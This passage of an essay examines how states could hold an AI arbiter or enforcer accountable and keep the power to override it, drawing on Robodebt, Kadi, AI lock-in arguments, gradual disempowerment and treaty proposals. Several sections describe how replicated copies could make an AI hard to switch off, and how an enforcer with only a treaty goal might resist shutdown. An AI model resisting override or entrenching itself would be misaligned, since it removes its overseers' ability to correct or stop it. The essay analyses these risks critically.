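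The law tied benefits to a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. If a person did not explain a discrepancy between the two, the software spread the year's income evenly. For example, if a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and lived on benefits for six months, the software would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The department could then demand money back.

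Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, income averaging had produced debts against 99,404 people.

Several checks could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked about the scheme's legality in 2017 and accepted the officials' answer, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but kept using averaging in the rest, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

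Two welfare recipients forced a change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. But the case also led it to ask the Solicitor-General for advice, and he said that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped the practice in November 2019, almost three years after the press had widely reported false debts. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion.

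Compensation took much longer. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading other officials, and cleared four other people. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the commission referred neither official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible, and that every investigation has now closed.

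Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and its worst failures came from people who hid what they knew, so it is poor evidence that an AI arbiter would make similar errors. It is more useful for understanding how mistakes get corrected. A lawyer could explain Robodebt's flaw in one sentence, and a recipient could check it against old payslips, but the flaws in a large AI model would be much harder to demonstrate. The tribunal's experience also suggests that victims need a forum that can change the rule as well as the result in each case.

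In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. Software helped choose whom to investigate, and for years it counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded a whole year's benefits back over small paperwork mistakes. The country's highest administrative court had full power to help the parents, but it approved this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. It took parents, their lawyers, journalists and two persistent members of parliament to expose the injustice.

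The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but the same prime minister led the next government, and redress has been slow. Officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Each parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000. The average was €40,400 and the total more than €1.7 billion, according to answers the government gave the Senate, or Eerste Kamer (2026).

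Many parents also claim compensation for further harm, such as damage to their health. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion. It may grow further, because on November 25, 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a wronged parent's children, as van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) reminded the minister responsible in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

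### The man on the UN's list

Norland's bankrupt owner faces a decision made above the level of the state. The closest precedent is a UN sanctions case that did not involve software. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, and the EU did so by passing a regulation. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence. At first he could not petition the committee himself and had to find a government willing to do it for him.

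A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out the Security Council's decisions. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008 and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi, because he had had no chance to learn the case against him and answer it. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and froze his assets again. In July 2013 the Court of Justice rejected that measure too, because nobody had produced evidence to support the reasons. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after eleven years.

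The case also changed the UN's procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear people on the al-Qaeda list, and the Secretary-General appointed the first one in 2010. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee opposes it or the Council decides otherwise.

The EU judges could help Kadi without reviewing the UN's own decision, because the EU had needed a law to freeze his money and they could annul that law. An AI enforcer that locked a company's chips or cut off its payments directly might leave no such law for a court to annul. A treaty could prevent this by requiring a national official to approve each ruling before it took effect. The company could then challenge the official's decision at home. But a ruling might take effect in Norland and fail in Estmark, so the system would coordinate less.

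Governments objected that showing suspects the evidence could expose informants and help terrorists. Estmark would probably object for similar reasons if the owner asked to see the accident record.

### Ten thousand rulings a day

Kadi's case occupied several courts for years. A coordinating AI might produce more disputes in a morning than those courts hear in a year. Suppose it issues 10,000 rulings a day, 1 percent of them wrong, and 200 human reviewers read five rulings each, or 1,000 in total. If they pick those 1,000 at random, they will see only about 10 of the 100 wrong rulings. Reading every ruling would take 2,000 reviewers.

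Random checks are still useful for judging the system as a whole. If reviewers can recognise a wrong ruling when they read one, they could use a month of these samples to estimate the error rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. That would help a parliament decide whether to renew the operator's contract, but it wouldn't help most of the people who lost because of a wrong ruling.

Appeals could direct the reviewers to the right cases. Suppose 60 percent of the people the system wrongs appeal, and 2 percent of those it treats correctly. Reviewers would receive 258 appeals a day, 60 of them justified, and could spend nearly four times as long on each. But if only a tenth of the victims appealed, reviewers would see no more errors than in a random sample. That is a real danger, since only about 40 percent of people in the early trials of Robodebt responded to the department. Some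 victims, such as citizens from whom the system had wrongly withheld a record, would never know they had anything to appeal.

A second AI could search for suspicious rulings instead. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rulings were wrong. If the second AI flagged 80 percent of the wrong rulings and 5 percent of the correct ones, reviewers would have 575 to read, including 80 errors. If it shared the first system's blind spots and flagged only 20 percent of the wrong rulings, reviewers would see only 20 errors.

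| How reviewers choose what to read | Rulings they read | Wrong rulings among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1,000 | 10 |
| Appeals, if 60% of victims appeal | 258 | 60 |
| Appeals, if 10% of victims appeal | 208 | 10 |
| Second AI with different weaknesses | 575 | 80 |
| Second AI with similar weaknesses | 515 | 20 |

The rates are invented, but they suggest that a good second AI would help a great deal, and that it should come from a different developer. Combining it with appeals and a small random sample would be better still, because each could catch errors that the others miss. The second AI can direct people to a doubtful ruling, but people must still pass judgement and impose any consequences, so it would not be a forum in Bovens's sense.

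Software also has an advantage over human courts in correcting mistakes. If one mistranslated word caused 300 wrong rulings, a single successful appeal could correct all of them, provided the operator had to find and reopen similar cases. The Australian department instead applied each tribunal decision only to the person who had won.

### Courts for AI

Some developers train their models on a written statement of principles called a constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that the public write it. The process would begin with public education and open proposals. A smaller group of experts and representatives would then draft the text in private, and the public would ratify it, perhaps by referendum. Developers would have to train every powerful model in the country on the result.

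An AI court would hear complaints that a model had violated the constitution. Its decisions would serve as precedents for training later models, and a model could cite those most relevant to its own rulings. Independent auditors would check whether models complied.

This supplies two parts of accountability, a public standard and a forum. It is weaker on explanation. Abiri concedes that the reasoning behind a single decision would often remain opaque, and the precedent a model cites may not be what produced its ruling. It is also weak on consequences, because developers cannot constantly retrain models already in use, so a victory in court might mainly benefit users of the next version. One of his ideas for enforcement is to protect developers from liability if they trained their models properly. That would encourage them to comply, but it could leave Norland's owner with nobody to sue.

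He also doesn't solve enforcement across borders, which matters more for a coordinating AI than for most systems. His constitution draws its authority from one political community, so Norland and Estmark would either write two constitutions for one arbiter or agree on a common text, and they would probably need a shared court to interpret it.

In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose putting the court inside the AI company. Users could flag an answer with a button, and the model could flag cases where it was unsure how to apply its rules. An AI would sort the complaints, but five to seven full-time human staff would decide which cases to take. They would invite written arguments from the public and publish their reasons. New models would train on these opinions, and existing ones might look them up while working, which could partly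 solve Abiri's retraining problem.

Darmon and Reed would use precedent to handle the large number of cases. They contrast their court with the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review decisions about posts on its platforms. The Board issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years, and each applied only to nearly identical posts. A model can learn a general principle from a few well-reasoned opinions and apply it to millions of cases. This is an advantage, but a ruling about accident records could also change how the model handled border disputes, an effect no judge would have considered.

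Their court was meant for companies' general-purpose models, not for an arbiter between states, and it would be better at providing interpretation and published reasons than redress, so the owner might win an important precedent and still have no company. The judges would also be employees of the firm whose product they were judging, although Darmon and Reed are open to outside members. The first filter worries me mainly because it might require a minimum number of users to report the same problem.

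 A company that was the only victim of a mistranslation might then never reach the human judges.

### Money and reasons

A compensation fund could pay the owner without first settling who was to blame. Oil importers already pay into international funds that compensate the victims of tanker spills without proof of fault. If the arbiter's 100 wrong rulings a day caused an average loss of €20,000 each, a €200 charge on every ruling would cover the losses.

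A fund can compensate people harmed by the system's mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to explain those mistakes or decide who was at fault. It could also make errors easier to tolerate, unless the developer and operator had to pay more when the system made more of them. Nor can money repair every harm. Several people died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands.

The Dutch experience suggests that victims want more than money. Parents with further claims can use a government website, where they may get an offer within a month, or tell their story to the foundation, which takes about three times as long. Dagblad010 reports that four in five choose the foundation. Some may expect a larger payment or more help, but many probably want somebody to listen to them.

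A duty to give reasons would provide the explanation that a fund does not. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open its rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. An explanation would have helped people who received Robodebt notices, which did not show how the department had calculated the debt. A recipient who saw A$500 of income listed for a fortnight without work would have spotted the mistake.

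Reasons are less useful when the reader cannot check them. If the arbiter told the owner that the company had "concealed" an accident, the owner would still need the original report and a translator to find the error. Reasons also have no effect unless a forum can act on them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri therefore pairs reasons with an impartial second review, published deadlines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the result.

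None of these remedies stops the four parties from blaming one another. The treaty could prevent this by naming one of them in advance, probably the operator, as liable to anyone the system injures. The operator could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Treaties on nuclear accidents similarly make the plant's operator liable even if a supplier caused the accident. The owner would have one defendant and would not need to understand how the model worked. But the founding states would have to waive the operator's immunity, and Estmark would have to accept judgements from Norland's courts.

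## Could it later be changed or switched off?

If the arbiter kept making errors like the one that bankrupted Norland's power company, compensation would not be enough. The founding states would want to rewrite its rules, replace it or switch it off. People have eventually changed most human institutions, though sometimes only after those in charge died. An AI system need not age or die, so its founders would have to decide in advance how anyone could remove it.

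### Why human institutions change

People write constitutions to last, but only half survive more than 19 years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), covered 792 constitutions adopted since 1789. It put the mean lifespan at 17 years and estimated that half were gone by age 18 and 81 percent by age 50.

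If constitutions faced a constant 3.6 percent chance of replacement each year, half would be replaced within about 19 years (0.964^19 ≈ 0.5). If an AI system cut that yearly chance to 0.1 percent, it would take about 693 years. In practice, the risk varies with a constitution's age. It is highest at around ten and thirty-five years, and drops noticeably only as the constitution nears fifty.

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Wars and coups bring in new rulers who never agreed to the old terms. Constitutions also become outdated as the world changes. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A constitution's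 meaning can also change while its text stays the same, as it has in the United States, where judges have adapted an eighteenth-century document to modern life.

Constitutions that are easy to amend last much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a fairly flexible one has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for a fairly rigid one. A leader who can amend the rules has less reason to replace them. Founders of a coordinating AI might make it easy to amend for the same reason, if somebody could overthrow it. Rigid constitutions end sooner because somebody is able to overthrow them, so if nobody could overthrow the AI, rigid rules might last as long as flexible ones.

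### How AI could remove the causes

The most detailed argument that this could happen comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. Lock-in is a state of affairs in which rules or values can no longer be changed, for a very long time or for ever. They assume that AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution could then hold itself to fixed rules in five steps:

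1. The founders store their rules in an AI model as well as in a text. A text leaves gaps, but the founders could question the model about thousands of imaginary cases until its answers matched their intentions.
2. Computers keep copies of the model in many places and repair damaged ones by comparing them. If each copy of a piece of data had a 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent.
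3. AI systems loyal to the rules take over the work of officials, police and soldiers. The institution then no longer depends on people who might grow old, lose faith or join a coup.
4. When a hard case comes up, the institution loads a fresh copy of the original model, which has had no chance to drift, and asks it to decide. Other fresh copies test and supervise the systems that have been learning on the job.
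5. The institution watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival power or a weapon that could destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, but they do not claim that this is likely. They are confident that it could store its rules and defeat opponents, but less sure that AI systems would stay loyal.

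Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares reloading the original model to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls third-party enforcers of this kind "treaty bots". Norland and Estmark might want one because neither trusts the other's promises, but later generations in both countries could not withdraw from the treaty.

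### Doubts about permanence

The argument depends on conditions that would be hard to meet. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. An enforcer stronger than every government might come close to meeting these conditions, but an arbiter between two states that keep their own armies would fall far short.

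Lock-in also needs AI systems that reliably do what their makers intended, which nobody can yet guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires only an easier version of this, because the AI would not have to be smarter than people and an institution without rivals could run slow and expensive checks. If even the easier version proved impossible, they would expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so ordinary politics would not return.

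The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a long life produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Loading a fresh copy would only partly solve this, because a model saved in 2030 would still have to learn a century of history before it could judge a case in 2130, and what it learned might change its ruling. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving several copies the facts in different orders and comparing their answers. This would catch random drift but could miss a mistake that every copy made. As a last resort, the institution could ban the study of troubling ideas, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. That might preserve the rules, but few of their founders would have wanted the resulting society.

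Karnofsky (2021), a proponent of the lock-in argument, called his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument remains theoretical because nobody has run such an institution for even a year.

Past change gives only limited reassurance that the AI could later be removed. Forethought answers the objection that everything has always changed by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still comes to rest. The comparison doesn't prove that history will settle, but it shows why past change can't rule that out. Norland also doesn't need to settle whether an institution could last a million years, because if voters could not remove the AI for even a century, almost everyone who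 had agreed to it would be dead by then.

### May one generation bind the next?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson said that the dead have no rights over the living. He used a French table of mortality to work out how long a generation's decisions should bind. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, and that to enforce one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". His figure matches the median lifespan of constitutions by coincidence, and the same method would give a longer term today because people live longer.

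Jefferson anticipated the objection that a new generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He thought repeal was a poor substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can protect a law that most people no longer want. His argument is stronger for a coordinating AI, because those who wanted to remove it would have to overcome the same obstacles and perhaps also the system's influence over what voters and ministers knew.

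In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, from February 1790, Madison answered that a government which expired every generation would lose the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would create new factions, and if they could not agree, the country might have no government. The living also inherit benefits, not only burdens. A generation that borrows to repel an invader may fairly leave part of the debt to descendants who would otherwise have been born under foreign rule. Similarly, if Norland and Estmark accepted an AI enforcer to avoid a war, their grandchildren would be among those it saved.

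Madison thought that people who do not object to an established constitution have tacitly agreed to it. He admitted that this idea could be abused, but could not see how society would work without it. Silence is some evidence of consent when people could change something by speaking up. Under an AI that nobody can remove, people might stay silent because they are content or because they have given up, and a government could not tell which.

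### Five keys

Suppose the founders accept that later generations need an override, a procedure that lets humans cancel the system's decisions, amend its rules or switch it off. Five states each hold a key, and the founders must decide how many keys are needed to use the override.

The states may fail to stop a system that has become dangerous, or they may shut down a sound one because it ruled against them. Suppose each state, deciding independently, would back a justified override with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.3.

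| Keys needed | Justified override succeeds | Unjustified override succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 99% | 47% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% |
| Four of five | 74% | 3% |
| All five | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring unanimity blocks almost every bad attempt to change the system or switch it off, but it also blocks two thirds of the good ones. Requiring three keys would stop a dangerous system 94 percent of the time, but it would also shut down a sound one in about one attempt in six.

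It is generous to assume that the five states would decide independently. If three of them always followed the same great power, that power would control a three-key override by itself. Justified overrides would then succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 94, and unjustified ones 30 percent instead of 16.

An override that is easy to use also weakens the system's guarantees. Suppose Estmark closes a military AI programme because the system will make Norland do the same, and somebody attempts an unjustified override every year with the odds in the table. The system would have a 17 percent chance of lasting ten years under a three-key rule, compared with 73 percent under a four-key rule and 98 percent under unanimity. Under the three-key rule, Estmark would be unwise to give up its programme, because the guarantee it got in return would probably not last the decade. The founders want the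 system to hold states to deals they come to regret, but an override is also a way out of those deals.

Requiring more states to remove the system than to pause it would ease this conflict. For example, the treaty might let any two states pause it for thirty days but require four to remove it. A dangerous system would almost certainly be stopped quickly, and the other states would have a month to examine the evidence. Nearly half of the unjustified attempts to pause it would also succeed, but each would suspend the system for a month rather than end the treaty. The founders could limit how often a state may request a pause, to prevent states from keeping the system off with monthly requests.

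The keys are useful only if they can actually change the system or switch it off. Keeping copies in many places protects a system against earthquakes and sabotage, but it also makes the system harder for its founders to switch off, because they would have to find and disable every copy. The states could agree on a short list of permitted sites and inspect them. They would also need a system that treats a valid override as part of its rules. If its only aim were to enforce the treaty, it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

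### Sunset clauses, exits and stages

A sunset clause puts Jefferson's idea into practice by ending the system's mandate on a fixed date unless states renew it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the system, whereas an override requires opponents to win a vote to remove it. If renewal requires four of the five states, any two can end the system by withholding their votes. With the same odds as before, a dangerous system would lapse 99 percent of the time, but a sound one would also lapse 47 percent of the time, leaving the gap in government that Madison feared.

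This is a familiar problem at the UN, where two vetoes blocked the renewal of the panel on Iran sanctions. A treaty could reduce the risk by keeping the AI's rules in force if the states failed to renew its mandate. A human panel would apply those rules until the states agreed on something else. The founders would have to keep paying for enough staff to take over, even though they hoped not to need them.

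A right of exit lets one state leave without the others' consent. It works well when the system is an arbiter, since Norland can leave while Estmark and the others keep using it. It is more dangerous when the system prevents a race, because a single departure may start one. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. A longer notice period would give the remaining states more time to respond, but it would also keep a state under a system it believed was harming it.

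Founders could also grant powers in stages. The system might begin as an adviser, then decide small disputes, and receive the means to enforce its rulings only after years of good results. A pause in AI development like the one in *AI 2040* would allow more time for each stage. Granting powers gradually is sensible because states would find many faults while they were still easy to correct. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can also reach lock-in by stages. Its leaders could first make it stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it stable for centuries, without facing any decision that looked permanent. It would be safer to return the system to its previous stage after a set period unless the states voted to keep the new powers.

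### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

A state can keep the legal power to switch off an AI system but lose the practical ability to do so. Suppose Norland has 400 officials who could handle its disputes without the AI. Each year 8 percent of them leave, and the government does not replace them because the AI does the work well. If running the service by hand takes 200 people, Norland loses the ability to do without the AI in the ninth year, even though no parliament has voted to make the system permanent and the text of the override has not changed.

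Dependence on the system would also make an override less likely to succeed. If switching it off meant closing ports and hospitals, each state might back a justified override with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. A three-key override would then succeed 32 percent of the time instead of 94 percent. The fictional Consensus-1 is an extreme case of dependence, because it ran on chips that could run nothing else.

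*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could lose the ability to change or switch off such systems without any AI seizing power. People influence governments by voting and also, less visibly, because governments need them. A state needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so even a dictator cannot ignore everyone. If AI did this work, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Something similar already happens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond to them less.

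Competition would push governments to hand control to AI, because a state that kept humans in charge of its defence or economy might fall behind one that did not. People would stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would make the AI harder to replace. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant, and the people reviewing the answers might need AI to understand them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that humans could "nominally maintain sovereignty" while losing most of their influence over decisions.

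*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a reason why the loss might be hard to reverse. Once human skill in government falls below a certain level, rebuilding it means spending money on people who are worse at the job than the AI already doing it. A government that budgets one year at a time will never find that worthwhile. Norland would have to treat its 400 officials as insurance, much as countries pay for armies in peacetime.

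In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts describe societies sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He thinks they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that could slow or reverse the slide. He expects serious conflict even before the most powerful AI arrives, because people will respond to what they think is coming.

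The possibility that people would resist is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, and the hostility to AI rule in recent American polls makes it more plausible. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that a state with AI police could stop protests before they had any effect. If they are right, opposition would have to come early, while governments still needed the protesters. Neither side has a close precedent, since no state has ever been able to do without its population.

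Countries can test how much they depend on the system. Norland could switch it off for a week every year, without telling most officials when, and have people do the work. The override would still be a real option if the courts and ports kept running. If the government kept postponing the test because it was too risky, that would be a warning that the country might no longer be able to switch the system off safely.

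### What might deserve to be permanent

Lasting rules have advantages. Elkins and colleagues lean towards the view that stable constitutions are good for democracy, because parties, courts and habits need time to develop around them. Citizens also learn where the limits are and become better at defending them. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years attracted about four times as much foreign investment as the others, though stable countries may be better at both keeping their constitutions and attracting investment.

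Some rules seem to deserve protection even from majorities. A ban on slavery protects people whom a majority might otherwise exclude from politics, and a ban on coups protects everyone's chance to choose again. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted by Hanson, describes a "lock-in paradox" in which societies may have to lock in a few institutions and ideas to prevent somebody from locking in far more. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that could change only in a few approved ways, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection.

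Hanson thinks this underestimates the danger of the protector. A central power strong enough to stop anyone else from locking in the world's values could lock them in itself. An AI that enforced a worldwide ban on coups would also have to decide which changes of government counted as coups.

Moral views also change, sometimes about rules that people had thought beyond question. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. When the country abolished slavery in 1865, it made an exception for the punishment of crime, and many Americans now want to remove that exception. An AI that faithfully enforced the wording of 1787 or 1865 would also have preserved its faults. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that systems built on the values of 2026 could be working against what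 people want by 2050.

The safest rule to entrench may be the override. The founders could forbid the AI and any temporary majority of states from abolishing the keys, moving the system to undeclared sites or closing the human services that would replace it. This would bind later generations only to preserve their power to choose. It would also be fairly easy to enforce. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution restrains rulers mainly by giving citizens a clear line, so that they recognise a violation at the same time and can expect others to join them in resisting it. "The system must stop within 24 hours of the third key" is such a line, because anyone could check whether the system had stopped in time.

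## Can countries coordinate with AI but keep the authority themselves?

States need an override only if they have first given an AI system some authority. Norland and Estmark could instead let AI gather facts, draft compromises or bargain for them, and leave every binding decision to people. They would keep their authority as long as either government could reject the AI's advice without facing consequences it considered unacceptable. Otherwise, the advice would be binding in practice, even if the treaty called it advisory.

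### A treaty that people enforce

A treaty can constrain governments without giving AI any power over them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and wants to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

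The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many calculations. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition would also track down the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. If each chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one. Small hidden clusters would therefore matter little at first.

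Smaller training runs would produce more capable models as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a little over four years into the treaty, a run at the lower limit would produce a model as capable as a run at the upper limit could have produced at the start. So the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview the people able to do such research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting a project.

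At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement, so neither could outvote the other. A separate draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would give seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. No member would have a veto, and most decisions would take a simple majority. But at least ten of the fifteen members would have to attend, so the five permanent members and one other member could still block a decision by staying away.

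Either version would let states check on each other and punish cheating together, which is most of what an AI enforcer is meant to provide. But neither could make the United States or China comply if that country was willing to bear the penalties, or help Norland and Estmark with their accident record.

Inspectors could use AI to sift power records and shipping data without giving it any authority. Keeping authority from the AI would be harder in an emergency. Under the website's draft, the agency's director-general could change the training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last thirty days without the council's approval. If the director-general relied on an AI to recognise the danger, its estimates might in practice become law for a month at a time. The council could vote the change down afterwards, but few members would do so without their own experts to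 explain why the estimate was wrong.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an obedient superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control. They suggest joint controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is reasonable for the world as a whole, but it offers little to a dissident researcher whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch her. The surveillance could begin as soon as the treaty takes effect, while the benefit depends on how soon somebody would otherwise have built a superintelligence.

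The treaty may also need to be stricter than its drafters hoped. They warned that once an AI can automate much of AI research, limits on training will not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models. A year later, AI companies are much closer to building such an AI.

### Deterrence among several powers

States could also restrain one another with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang, describes a balance it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state would expect to gain by trying. Plan A in *AI 2040* relies on a similar threat.

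A more ambitious version adds an international body. States would move most of the world's advanced chips to a few monitored sites, where the body would develop safe AI and let members use it for approved purposes. Several states would keep the means to stop the body. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could together switch off the chips. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites with missiles, so the body would build them far from cities.

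Unlike the ban on large training runs, this plan lets AI progress continue, and it lets states halt a dangerous project without waiting for the great powers to agree. In a group of twenty states, any six could halt a dangerous project, but they could also shut down a safe one because of a trade quarrel.

The plan leaves authority with states but divides it very unequally. If Norland had no missiles, its only authority would be a share in the off switch. Under the plan, willing states would also threaten reluctant ones with intervention to make them join, which weakens any claim that members consented. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

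The body's milder penalty is to cut a country off from its AI models. That would inconvenience a country that had other ways to run its hospitals and banks, but a country without them would in effect have to follow the body's advice, although that advice would come from people rather than an AI.

### A mediator that drafts

Treaties like these require rivals to agree, and AI might help them do so. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

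Small groups of British adults considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The machine then used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts, with a voting rule that, unlike the Borda count, prevents near-copies of a statement from affecting the result. Members ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner and received a revised version.

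To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. In other groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64 to 68 percent of the time.

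The researchers also measured how much each group agreed by subtracting the minority's percentage share from the majority's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose after groups used the machine, but not after people only read one another's opinions.

This is good evidence that AI can draft well for people who want common ground. Its margin over human mediators was modest, and speed may be the greater advantage. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the machine, notes that it took seconds, while people took several minutes. But the participants lost nothing by agreeing. Norland and Estmark would have to live with the result, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its position if it knew the machine would use that position to predict its vote.

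The essay also reports that the machine gave minority views more than proportional weight after processing the criticisms. Designers can change such weights by choosing another voting rule. The essay also warns that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. Among states, the mediator might therefore misjudge small countries more often than large ones.

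The machine changed people's opinions as well as recording them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a more modest assistant that suggested wording during online political arguments. Users could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and nobody's policy positions changed. That kind of help may be safer for diplomats, whose job is to represent their government's position. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Negotiators who worked out a compromise together may well defend it better at home.

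A mediator, like any system that only makes proposals, has some power over the outcome if ministers see only its drafts. Each government could guard against this by keeping the right to submit its own draft and using it now and then.

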